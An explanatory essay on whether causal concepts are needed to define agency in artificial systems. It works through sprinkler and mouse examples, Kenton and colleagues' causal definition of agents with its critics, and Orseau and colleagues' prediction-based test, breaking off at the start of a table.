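# Is the concept of cause needed to specify agency in artificial systems?

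## The question and the terms it turns on

An agent is a system that steers outcomes toward a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reports that biology, philosophy and computer science all use roughly this definition. People, animals and firms meet it without much dispute, but machines are harder to classify. To decide which machines are agents, or to specify how a goal-directed machine should behave, we have to define "steers". The obvious meaning is "causes", in the sense that the agent does something and the world turns out differently because of it.

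Not everyone accepts that agency must be specified in terms of cause. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) described purposeful machines such as target-seeking torpedoes and held that purposefulness in their sense is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". By contrast, the AI safety researchers Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, in the first post of their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, describe a goal-directed system as one whose goals cause its behaviour. They treat influence and response as causal concepts too.

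### One machine, five descriptions

A garden sprinkler with a rain sensor is complex enough to show what the rival vocabularies refer to. Its controller opens the valve on dry days and shuts it on wet ones, and the lawn stays green.

In terms of *cause*, the controller matters because of what would happen if someone interfered with it. If someone forced the valve shut in a dry week, the lawn would turn brown. In this interventionist sense, associated above all with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, A causes B if changing A from outside would change B. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues add in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, the second post of the series, that the relation runs one way. Making the grass green tomorrow does not affect the sprinkler today, as long as nobody predicts it.

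An engineer might leave all that out and describe the system only by its input, a moisture reading, and its output, a valve position. *Inputs* are the variables a modeller treats as set from outside the system, and *outputs* are those the modeller treats as produced by it. Rosenblueth and colleagues worked this way, though their definitions rely on cause more than their conclusion does. They define an output as "any change produced in the surroundings by the object" and an input as an outside event that modifies the object, and both "produced" and "modifies" are causal verbs. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) avoids these verbs. It assumes a system that takes a sequence of inputs and returns a sequence of outputs, and describes the system by a function from the history so far to probabilities for the next output. The modeller still has to decide which variables are inputs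 and which are outputs.

*Influence* is how much difference one part of a system makes to another. A sprinkler has more influence in a desert than in a rainforest. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in the third post of the causal series, point out that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of users. One can measure influence by how strongly two things vary together, or by how much one changes when somebody interferes with the other. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) treats these as separate quantities because measuring a causal effect requires perturbing the source.

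*Predictability* is how well a specified observer, with specified information, can forecast what a system does or what results from it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat something as an agent, with beliefs and desires, when doing so helps us predict it. He called this the intentional stance. For example, assuming that the sprinkler wants the lawn green lets us predict its behavior about as well as knowing the controller's actual rule.

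Some writers look for agency in an observer's ignorance, like that of a neighbour on holiday who does not know whether the sprinkler is running today. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, observes that people speak of actions when they cannot see or understand the mechanism behind an event, and stop once they can, as happened with lightning. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, goes further, arguing that for any truly autonomous system there are questions about its future behaviour that no algorithm can settle.

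An agent's actions can be hard to predict even when their outcome is not, so *unpredictability* in this sense conflicts less with the intentional stance than it may seem to. The neighbour cannot predict when the sprinkler will run but can predict with some confidence that the lawn will be green. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* gives the sharper example of a weak chess player who cannot guess Garry Kasparov's moves but can easily guess who will win their game.

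### Observing and intervening

Whether cause adds anything to the other vocabularies depends on the difference between observing that something has happened and making it happen. Structural causal models state that difference exactly. Such a model is a set of equations, one for each variable, giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. The rule by which a variable depends on its direct causes is its *mechanism*. Hammond and colleagues use a three-variable model that fits the sprinkler above:

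- Rain (R): yes on 30% of days, no on 70%.
- Sprinkler (S): on if R = no, otherwise off.
- Grass (G): green if R = yes or S = on, otherwise brown.

Suppose someone picks out from the records the days when the sprinkler was off. The grass was green on all of them, because the sprinkler is off only when it rains, and rain is enough to make the grass green. So P(G = green | S = off) = 1. This is *conditioning*, which means updating a probability after observing a value, whatever produced that value.

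Now suppose someone padlocks the valve shut. Then only rain waters the lawn, and it falls on 30% of days, so P(G = green | do(S = off)) = 0.3. The "do" marks an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the notation of *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the intervention replaces the sprinkler's equation with the constant S = off and leaves the other equations unchanged.

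Write A for the action, O for the outcome and r for the weather, and the gap between the two numbers comes down to a single weight:

P(O | A = a) = Σ P(r | A = a) · P(O | A = a, r)

P(O | do(A = a)) = Σ P(r) · P(O | A = a, r)

Both sums run over the possible weathers. Someone who conditions learns about the weather from the sprinkler, and so weights rain by P(rain | off) = 1. Someone who has padlocked the valve learns nothing about the weather from its being shut, and weights rain by its ordinary 0.3. Rain is a *confounder* here, a common cause of the sprinkler's state and the grass's colour. (The lower formula holds because the model contains no other common cause.)

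The 0.3 cannot be found from the records alone, because they include no dry day with the sprinkler off. Finding it requires either the equations or an experiment. More generally, Hammond and colleagues note that a joint probability distribution without a causal graph does not determine the effect of any intervention. The AI textbook *Foundations of computational agents* says that standard probability theory cannot express the sentence "Mud does not cause rain".

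A padlock is a *hard* intervention. A *soft* one changes the mechanism without cutting the variable off from its causes. For example, if someone adjusts the controller so that it waters on only half of the dry days, the grass is green 65% of the time. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives gene knockout as an example of a hard intervention and gene silencing as an example of a soft one. Hard interventions assume that one can change part of the system while the rest stays as it was. Mooij (2018), in *Causality I*, calls this modularity. Stretching a tarpaulin over the garden would keep the sprinkler's water off the lawn, but it would also keep the rain off, so it does not count as do(S = off).

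In the sprinkler model, the confounder hides a real effect. Confounders are usually introduced as things that create correlations where there is no effect, and the model would have one of that kind if the hose were disconnected, so that the sprinkler switched on and off as before but delivered no water.

| How often the grass is green | Hose connected | Hose disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| On days when the sprinkler happened to be on | 100% | 0% |
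| On days when the sprinkler happened to be off | 100% | 100% |
| If someone forces it on every day | 100% | 30% |
| If someone forces it off every day | 30% | 30% |

A gardener who relied on the records would think the working sprinkler useless and the broken one harmful. Machines that react to their surroundings routinely produce misleading records like these, because whatever the sensor detects may also affect the outcome.

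If a coin toss had controlled the sprinkler, the records and the experiment would give the same result. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) defines a hard intervention broadly enough to include the coin toss, as any replacement of a variable's mechanism with a fixed distribution that ignores the variable's causes. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) similarly observes that in information theory, the statistical dependence between input and output can be interpreted causally in a simple channel, but that confounders make this a problem in larger networks. So it is easiest to specify agency without the concept of cause when nothing confounds the action and its outcome.

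We can also ask about a particular day. Suppose the sprinkler was on yesterday and the grass was green. Would the grass have been green if the sprinkler had been off? The sprinkler runs only in dry weather, so yesterday was dry, and without watering the grass would have been brown. The probability of green grass is therefore 0. Hammond and colleagues use this as their example of a *counterfactual*. The probability of green grass with the sprinkler off is thus 1 if one has seen it off, 0.3 if one has switched it off, and 0 if one is imagining it off on a day when it was on.

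### Needed for what?

What "needed" means depends on who is asking whether cause is needed. An observer who wants to know whether a sprinkler is an agent needs a definition of agency. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for acting on what it observes) if its actions affected the world differently, so their definition relies on cause. Orseau and colleagues use only the record of the system's inputs and outputs.

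A designer's specification may refer only to an input and an output, as in "Open the valve when the sensor reads dry", or it may refer to effects, as in "Keep the lawn green without draining the neighbour's well". Everitt and colleagues also refer to effects when they hope for agents that influence the world in positive ways and respond appropriately to instructions.

Finally, the machine may need a *world model*, an internal representation of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Whether that model must distinguish "I see the valve shut" from "I shut the valve" depends on what the machine must contain to do its job well, not on how the observer or designer describes the machine.

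An argument about one of these needs does not automatically apply to the others. The sprinkler controller contains no model of anything, though an observer may classify it by a causal definition and its designer may have thought hard about its effects on the lawn. Conversely, if capable machines turned out to need causal models, an observer could still identify them by their behaviour, using a test with no causal terms. Connecting the questions requires a proof. MacDermott and colleagues promise a proof that adaptation requires the agent to have a causal model, which would tie their definition of agency to a claim about the machine's internal workings.

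### Four test cases

The rock example comes from Kenton and colleagues. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so nothing could reduce the flow of water more. It has a real effect, anyone can predict what it will do, and the goal "stop the water" fits its behaviour perfectly. Almost nobody wants to call the rock an agent, but it is hard to exclude with a definition based only on how well an object serves some goal.

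Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the command" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Kenton and colleagues consider what happens if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat follows its old rule and makes a cold room colder, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Whether the system counts as an agent then depends largely on whether "the system" includes the designers.

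Another case is a *random-number generator wired to a motor*, which turns left or right according to the number drawn. Its influence on whatever the motor moves is real by either measure, since nothing confounds the relation between the motor's turns and their results. No observer can predict which way it will turn, and it has no goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues cited a similar device, the roulette wheel, which is designed to have no purpose, against the view that all machines are purposeful.

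The last case is a *trained policy that no longer learns*. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trial and error against a reward; when training stops, the policy stays fixed. As Orseau and colleagues note, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo plays at a high level even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its numerical weights. It is unclear whether such a policy should even be called adaptive. Abel and colleagues observe that it is adaptive if any change of output with input counts, but fixed if one considers the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. Language models are harder still to classify because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, users can teach them some things in the prompt.

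### Who stands where

In the lecture *First-principles definitions of agents*, Baltieri (2023) sorted existing definitions into prediction-based, causality-based and relational ones. On a *prediction-based* definition, one treats a system as if it were an agent because that helps to predict it. Baltieri puts the work of Orseau and colleagues in this group, along with the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience on which an agent performs approximate statistical inference about its environment. Such definitions require little knowledge of what the system is made of, but Baltieri considers it a weakness that they do not distinguish a real agent from something that only behaves like one.

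*Causality-based* definitions make agency a property of the system itself. Kenton and colleagues give the clearest example, and two papers from 2026 continue in this direction. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* objects that predicting data with the intentional stance is different from finding causal mechanisms, and that the resulting attributions may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* extends the approach to groups of agents. It treats agency as rational, goal-driven behaviour, as a starting point rather than a full account of the philosophical concept. Baltieri lists independence from the observer as an advantage of causality-based definitions, but also lists doubts about that independence as a disadvantage, because the choice of variables is somewhat subjective. Baltieri's disadvantages also include the question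 of whether action has to involve causality at all.

*Relational* definitions define agency by a system's relation to its environment, to an observer or to other systems. One of Baltieri's examples, due to Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, counts a system as an agent if one can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs that change as Bayesian inference requires, even if those beliefs are wrong about its surroundings. Baltieri says it is not obvious how causal claims would enter such definitions, and worries that some of them count thermostats as agents.

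Some positions fall outside this division. The lecture has no class for unpredictability, but Biehl's account of actions and Azadi's account of autonomy look for agency where prediction fails, while sharing the prediction-based definitions' concern with observers. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) requires only that the way a system transforms its input can change over time. This is a condition on the system's internal information processing, not a full definition of agency. Abel and colleagues argue that every attribution of agency depends on a *frame*, a set of choices the modeller makes beforehand: where the system's boundary lies, what to refer to (the variables of a causal model, for instance) in deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which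 changes in behaviour count as adaptation. If they are right, causal definitions involve an observer, as predictive ones do.

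## Defining agents by cause

A person who waters a lawn and a rain sensor that does the same job could leave identical watering records, but they would behave differently if the garden changed. MacDermott and colleagues imagine a Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If someone replanted the lawn with grass that needs less water, Mr Jones would probably water it less. A rain-sensor controller would keep opening its valve every dry day, because its rule depends only on the weather.

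Kenton and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy on finding that its actions influenced the world differently. Observing a system in one unchanging environment cannot show whether it meets this definition, because the definition depends on what the system would do in other environments.

The definition also distinguishes trying to affect something from merely affecting it. Suppose Mr Jones's watering makes the grass green and the path muddy. If the path drained better, he would water just as much, so the mud is a side effect.

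Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, has a more general reason for putting cause at the centre. In the comments on the forum post where Kenton and colleagues announced the paper, he called causality a fundamental concept on which influence, response, incentives and agency all build. Presumably his reasoning is that an agent influences things and responds to them, so if both notions are causal, agency is too. For example, saying that the sprinkler influences the grass means that the grass would be different if someone changed the sprinkler, and saying that Mr Jones responds to the grass means that his watering would be different if someone changed the grass.

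MacDermott and colleagues extend this to eight respects in which a system can be more or less of an agent. These include how many options it has, how much its choices affect, how quickly and effectively it adapts, and how consistently it pursues one goal across different decisions. They treat each as the strength or quality of a causal relationship. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but a system can do well in one respect and badly in another. AlphaGo, for example, pursues one goal more consistently than a human does but has far fewer options.

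This is a good argument about what "influence" and "response" ordinarily mean, but it doesn't rule out a non-causal substitute, which is usually what people who want to drop cause are looking for.

It is also less clear that goals are causal. In the comments on the first post by Everitt and colleagues, someone defending its list of causal concepts explained that it left out preferences and goals because they might not be "inherently causal". *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* supports this doubt with an example in which one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. As a matter of logic, whatever raises one agent's utility lowers the other's, so no experiment could change one utility alone. The paper therefore treats a utility as a function of the variables in a causal model, not as a further variable with its own causes. On either treatment,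 the definition is causal because of the way a policy depends on its consequences.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

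A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. It can go right and find the cheese there, or slip left on one of the rare occasions when the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese | do(right)) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds the other 30% of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left (q = 0.1), the two success rates swap, and a mouse that knows about the move should start choosing left. Changing the floor so that the mouse usually slips has the same effect. The advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the mouse has reason to change its rule only when a change reverses the sign of this product.

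| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

An experimenter who tried only the first two rows would see no adaptation and might wrongly conclude that the mouse was not an agent. The experimenter could make the same mistake by moving the cheese and releasing the mouse only once, because the mouse would not have learned about the change and would run right as usual. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions made before the agent settles on a policy from those made afterwards, since the agent can adapt only to the first kind. To make the first kind of intervention, the experimenter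 changes the set-up for a long run of trials and waits until the mouse has finished learning.

### Treating mechanisms as variables

An ordinary structural causal model of this experiment has three variables: the mouse's choice (D), its position (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). The choice affects the position, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. The model does not represent that the mouse would choose differently if the cheese were elsewhere.

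To represent it, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a partner that stands for its mechanism. D, X and U are *object-level variables*, which describe what happens in a particular trial. The *mechanism variables* describe the rules that govern them: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the floor and the usual placement of the cheese. Causal arrows can run between mechanisms as well as between object-level variables. Here, arrows run from the floor's slipperiness and the cheese's usual placement to the mouse's decision rule, because changing either can change the rule.

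These arrows point the opposite way from those within a trial. In a trial, the mouse chooses before it reaches any cheese, but among the mechanisms, the placement of the cheese shapes the mouse's choice. The paper relates this to the researcher Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past through their model of the future. The mouse has learned from earlier trials where the cheese tends to be, so nothing actually travels back in time.

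Arrows between mechanisms are unusual in causal modelling, where researchers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent of each other. In the standard example, some countries are more mountainous than others, but altitude affects temperature by the same physical law in all of them, and changing the terrain would not change that law. Decision rules violate this assumption because they depend on how other things work. On this account, an agent can be detected because it violates a principle that holds in most of physics.

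An arrow into the decision rule is not enough to identify what the mouse wants, because the mouse adapts to both the floor and the cheese, though it presumably cares only about the cheese. Kenton and colleagues identify the goal by cutting causal connections and checking whether the mouse still adapts. They call an arrow from one mechanism to another *terminal* if it passes two tests, which are easiest to follow in the example.

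The arrow from the cheese placement to the decision rule is terminal because it passes two tests. First, the rule must still respond to the cheese placement when nothing downstream of getting the cheese depends on whether the mouse gets it. Nothing is downstream in this model, so the arrow passes. Second, the response must disappear when the mouse's choice has no effect. If the experimenter always puts the mouse in the right-hand square whatever it chose, the mouse has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves, so the arrow passes this test too.

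The arrow from the floor to the decision rule disappears if the experimenter hands out cheese on nine trials in ten regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse cared about its position only as a means to the cheese, so it no longer has a reason to respond to a change in the ice.

### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into two algorithms. The first takes the results of experiments and draws the causal graph:

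1. Choose two variables, which may be object-level variables or mechanisms. Hold everything else fixed by intervention, vary one of the pair and see whether the other changes. If it does for any setting of the rest, draw an arrow. Repeat for every pair, in both directions.
2. Check that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism and that no arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism. Otherwise, stop with an error.
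3. Apply the two cutting tests to each arrow between mechanisms, and mark those that pass both as terminal.

The second algorithm identifies agents from the graph. When a terminal arrow runs from one mechanism to another, the algorithm labels the first mechanism's variable a utility and the second's a decision. It labels all other variables chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows, directly or indirectly, belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the algorithm labels the choice a decision, getting the cheese a utility and the position a chance variable. In a system where X causes Y and Y causes Z but no mechanism responds to any other, the method correctly finds no agents.

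Decision theory usually starts by assuming who decides and what they want, but this procedure takes neither as given. The paper also uses the procedure to correct earlier causal models of a content recommender and of a reinforcement learner with two interacting parts.

The experiments would take a lot of computation. Asked about the running time on the forum, Kenton guessed that it grows with the square of the number of variables, which is the number of pairs. But for each pair, the procedure may have to try every combination of settings of the other variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Kenton suggested merging variables when there are too many, and expected this to preserve whether a system contains any agency but not how many agents it contains. Kenton had no results to support this at the time.

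### When the method is guaranteed to work

The paper's main theorem states that the two algorithms recover the correct graph of decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a single causally connected group, and no two agents' groups overlap.
- Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent responds with the rule that maximises its expected utility in every situation.
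- An agent that finds several rules equally good always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that respond to others through terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

In the proof, an agent's choice between 0 and 1 affects its utility through a chain of causes. The experimenter sets every link to copy the choice, so choosing 1 yields a utility of 1 and choosing 0 yields 0. A rational agent chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the last link, the agent switches to 0. If the experimenter also cuts the choice off from its effects, all decision rules become equally good, and an agent that breaks ties consistently no longer switches when the last link is reversed. The arrow from the utility's mechanism to the decision rule therefore passes both tests.

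The theorem applies to systems that are already games between rational players, and shows that experiments can recover which game it is. It can't show that whatever adapts in this way should be called an agent, which is a proposal about how to use the word. It also rests on the assumption that only decisions receive terminal arrows, which rules out by definition the most worrying kind of false alarm, a mechanism that adapts for the sake of its effects but belongs to no agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that under weaker conditions the method may wrongly label some variables as decisions. It will still find a real decision if the model includes the goal or a step on the way to it, the goal matters enough to shape behaviour, some available intervention would change the best policy, and the system can find out about that intervention.

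The paper describes the assumption of separate groups as the most problematic of the five, and gives two cases that violate it. One is an *assistance game*, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. The human knows what they want and acts, the robot watches and acts, and both have the same utility. The first algorithm draws the right causal graph, but the second assigns all the decisions to one agent because they all connect to one utility. This is a problem for AI safety because many designers hope to build robots that share their users' goals. The paper suggests that a condition on what each agent remembers might distinguish the human from the robot, but leaves this to future work.

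In the other case, two players each affect the other's utility, but the first player's action does not affect their own. The algorithms misclassify this player's decision as a chance variable. Yet the player's decision *rule* can greatly affect their own utility, because the other player may respond to it, as when someone gains from a reputation for returning favours. The assumptions about rationality exclude agents that use their decision rule to benefit in this way. Kenton and colleagues leave open which real agents learn to do so.

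### The rock, the thermostat and the frozen policy

The definition excludes the rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. It also excludes the random-number generator wired to a motor, since the generator would go on drawing numbers as before if someone reversed the motor's wiring.

The thermostat alone also doesn't count as an agent, because it would keep its old rule if someone converted the heater into a cooler. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly observes that a thermostat pursues its temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. But the thermostat together with the process that created it does count, because its designers would have taken the conversion into account. Kenton and colleagues also conclude that most policies produced by reinforcement learning are not agents on their own, because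 they stop adapting to changes in what their actions do once training ends. They count the training process as an agent, because training in the altered environment would have produced a different policy.

They admit that having to include a system's creation may seem inconvenient, but consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This has some merit, since a thermostat's behaviour is well suited to keeping a room warm because somebody wanted a warm room. But the same reasoning applies to a great many objects. A plug that a plumber cut to fit the pipe could be physically indistinguishable from the rock, yet only the plug meets the definition, because the plumber would have cut a larger one for a wider pipe and nobody made the rock. This difference in history may not help much in predicting what a machine will do once it has been built.

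Roman Leventov, commenting on the post by Kenton and colleagues, objected that most readers would find it strange to call a system plus its creation process an agent, because they think of agents as physical systems. Everitt partly addressed this in his replies by distinguishing "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, from things that inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. A human can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and so would count as a proper agent. Everitt described these thoughts as half-developed.

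MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the distinction quantitative by asking how long a system takes to adapt. A person can put on a coat in cold weather, whereas a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. One could measure this by intervening on mechanisms for different lengths of time and seeing which changes the system adapts to. The thermostat would then adapt only as fast as its designers can replace it, and a frozen policy only as fast as someone can retrain it. This measure seems more informative than a yes or no, particularly for anyone who wants to know whether a machine could adapt before its operators notice.

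Language models' weights usually stay fixed while people use them, so they look like frozen policies. But people can teach them things in the prompt. For that reason, MacDermott and colleagues place them at the highest of Dennett's levels of adaptation, alongside creatures that learn from others. That classification depends on whether we count a response to the prompt as a new policy or as the old policy receiving a new input.

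### Are the mechanisms really there?

Much of the criticism of the definition concerns the line between mechanisms and object-level variables. Ryan Carey, who later co-wrote the first post in the causal series, accepted that the idea works well once somebody has drawn that line, but a physical system doesn't come with the line drawn. To apply the definition, one has to know what counts as the system's policy, and whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of the system's influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant that joins a battle represents a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and concluded that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to identify them.

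Everitt replied that the line falls naturally in a repeated game, and pointed to an appendix of the paper that deserved more prominence. The appendix considers a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses one of several slot-machine arms and receives a reward. In an ordinary causal graph of two rounds, the second round's policy depends on the first round's arm and reward. The appendix simplifies this graph in two steps. It first removes the first round's arm and reward, so that the chain from the first round's reward mechanism through the reward to the later policy becomes a single arrow. It then merges each mechanism with its counterpart in the other round. Observing a merged mechanism means observing it in the second round, and intervening on it means setting it in both rounds. The resulting graph has an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy, and the paper's labelling algorithm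 correctly labels the choice of arm a decision and the reward a utility.

Where a situation recurs, mechanisms are whatever carries over from one round to the next, and object-level variables are whatever happens within a round. This answers much of Carey's objection. It also explains the apparently backward arrows, which summarise an ordinary chain of causes running forward through earlier rounds. It helps less with one-off decisions. An ant may fight a particular battle only once, so the rounds have to be generations of ants. Everitt accepted this consequence and treated both the ant's choice and the spinal reflex as agentic decisions by evolution, which would have produced different behaviour in a different world.

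Leventov goes further, arguing that a mechanism is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination" if nobody can intervene on it and its only trace is the object-level variable it governs. On this view, only somebody's belief about the mechanism physically exists, stored in a brain or a computer. Observations cause beliefs, so the arrows should run from the object-level variables to the mechanisms. In the mouse example, Leventov would put all three mechanisms inside the mouse's head, where it has learned them from experience.

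This is convincing only where its condition holds. An experimenter can salt the ice or move the cheese, so the slipperiness of the floor is as real as the floor. In a computer simulation, one can set every mechanism directly. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include a variable, even one for a mechanism, only if it is clear how to measure it and intervene on it. Leventov agreed with the advice but thought it contradicted much of the rest of the paper. The condition is hardest to meet for systems that nobody can rerun or reset, such as a society or a person's deepest preferences.

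Leventov also objected that reflective agents don't wait for the next round to change policy. A single event can lead a person to change policy in the middle of an interaction, and the other people involved may anticipate that. Such a system contains arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms, which the first algorithm rejects as an error. One could avoid the error by treating the change of mind as part of a larger policy, such as "do this, but if that happens, do something else", but any adaptation can be described this way. If a policy covers every possible experience, then even the mouse that learns where the cheese has gone is only following a fixed rule about what to do after a run of failures. To keep the definition from becoming empty, someone has to choose how long a round lasts. The choice is obvious for a mouse that an experimenter repeatedly places in the same three squares,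 but not for a person or a language model in a long conversation.

Everitt's most general defence was that the work's value is conceptual. It aims to clarify how concepts such as influence and agency relate to each other, so Everitt called the existence of practical algorithms for causal inference "almost irrelevant". When a commenter pointed out that the paper repeatedly mentions experiments, empirical data and real systems, Everitt conceded that "almost irrelevant" was a little too strong. In Everitt's view, the experiment needs to be possible in principle, because that gives the concepts a definite meaning, but the aim was never to "run a magical algorithm that lists all the agents in your environment".

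The defence works against the complaint that the experiments take too many resources, since a definition can be good even if it is impractical to apply. It works less well against Carey and Leventov, who doubted that even an ideal experimenter would know which experiment to run. The abstract of the 2023 journal version, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024), is more cautious than the original. In it, the authors offer to discover "the presence of agents", "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The first condition matters because, as Abel and colleagues emphasise, choosing different variables can change whether a system counts as an agent.

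### Later versions of the definition

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adapted the definition for AI systems in which language models use tools and work together. They say a system has *functional agency* if it meets three conditions. It must generate actions toward an objective, using information from its environment. It must be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes. And it must be able to adapt when that relation changes, in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

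Each condition comes in degrees. The degrees of the second follow Pearl's ranking of causal knowledge, which runs from correlations to the effects of interventions to counterfactuals.

| System | How it generates actions | What it represents about outcomes | How it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | From the current temperature | Nothing | It doesn't |
| Autonomous car | From the estimated state of the car and the road | Effects of interventions | To current conditions |
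| Robotic gripper | From the estimated position of the object | Effects of interventions | By updating its parameters |
| Language model | From the session so far | Correlations | Through its context |
| Human | From flexible knowledge and beliefs | Counterfactuals | By reflecting on how it learns |

This differs from the original in two ways. Kenton and colleagues test only whether behaviour adapts, whereas functional agency requires the system to have some representation of outcomes. Evolution adapts reflexes without representing anything, so it could pass the original test and fail this one. Miehling and colleagues also assess each device separately from its makers. They exclude the thermostat, and they allow a language model some adaptation even though its parameters stay fixed. These changes bring the definition closer to ordinary usage but make it depend on a claim about what the machine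 represents. The entry for language models is the most disputable in the table because it depends on whether such systems learn causal models or only correlations.

Functional agency concerns freedom in choosing the means to a given goal, not in choosing the goal. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* goes further and ranks agency in four levels: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating new goals, and determining one's own actions in the sense that matters for moral responsibility. It also groups Kenton and colleagues with writers who model agents from the outside, and objects that none of them explains how an action starts within the system. This is a fair description, since the mouse experiment can show that the decision rule changes when the cheese moves but doesn't examine how the mouse works. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose. The outside view may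 be enough to check whether a machine will work around an obstacle, but assessing moral responsibility may require knowing how an action starts.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* keeps the mechanism variables but points out that everything is an agent if any utility function is allowed. The rock, for example, perfectly maximises a utility that equals 5 whatever happens. This description makes no false predictions, but no interesting ones either. The paper therefore calls an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which restores the requirement that an agent adapt. For groups, the paper still uses causal models to describe the system, but it adds a criterion based on prediction. It ascribes agency to a group when treating the group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what the group does.

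## Defining agents by what an observer can and cannot predict

To test the mouse as Kenton and colleagues propose, an experimenter must move the cheese or change the floor. Someone who can only watch needs a different test, and most proposals for one start from Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett contrasted it with the *physical stance*, on which we predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. A falling stone gives us no reason to take the intentional stance, because Newton's laws explain its parabola and a desire to reach the ground would not. By contrast, nobody could predict a chess player's next move from the physics of the player's brain, but anyone who knows the game can rule out most of the bad moves.

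Saying which stance predicts a thing better doesn't obviously require any claim about what the thing causes.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer can describe a system as a *device*, by giving a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, or as an *agent*, by giving the function it optimises. The observer starts with even odds between the two and updates them by Bayes' rule:

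P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

In the most general version, each description starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose a robot makes ten moves, each to the left or the right, in a sequence that no simple rule captures. To describe the robot as a device, the observer has to list every move, which takes 10 bits at one bit each. Now suppose the observer is considering sixteen possible goals, such as reaching one of sixteen doors, and one of these goals fixes all ten moves. Naming that goal takes 4 bits. The odds in favour of "agent" are therefore 2⁻⁴ / 2⁻¹⁰ = 64 to 1.

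If the robot had made only one move, listing it would take 1 bit and naming the goal would still take 4, giving odds of 8 to 1 in favour of "device". Even an observer considering only two goals, one for each move, would get no better than even odds for "agent". Naming a goal saves bits only if the goal predicts a lot of behaviour. It must also take fewer bits than a simple rule that predicts the same behaviour, so a robot that turned left ten times in a row would look like a device.

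Orseau and colleagues tested this by moving a yellow triangle along various paths through a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle makes each move based on its previous move and the square in front of it. Described as an agent, it has one of the four balloons as its goal and usually takes a shortest route there, with some unknown error rate. The table gives the negative log probability of each path under each description, converted to bits. A difference of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the description with the lower number.

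| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
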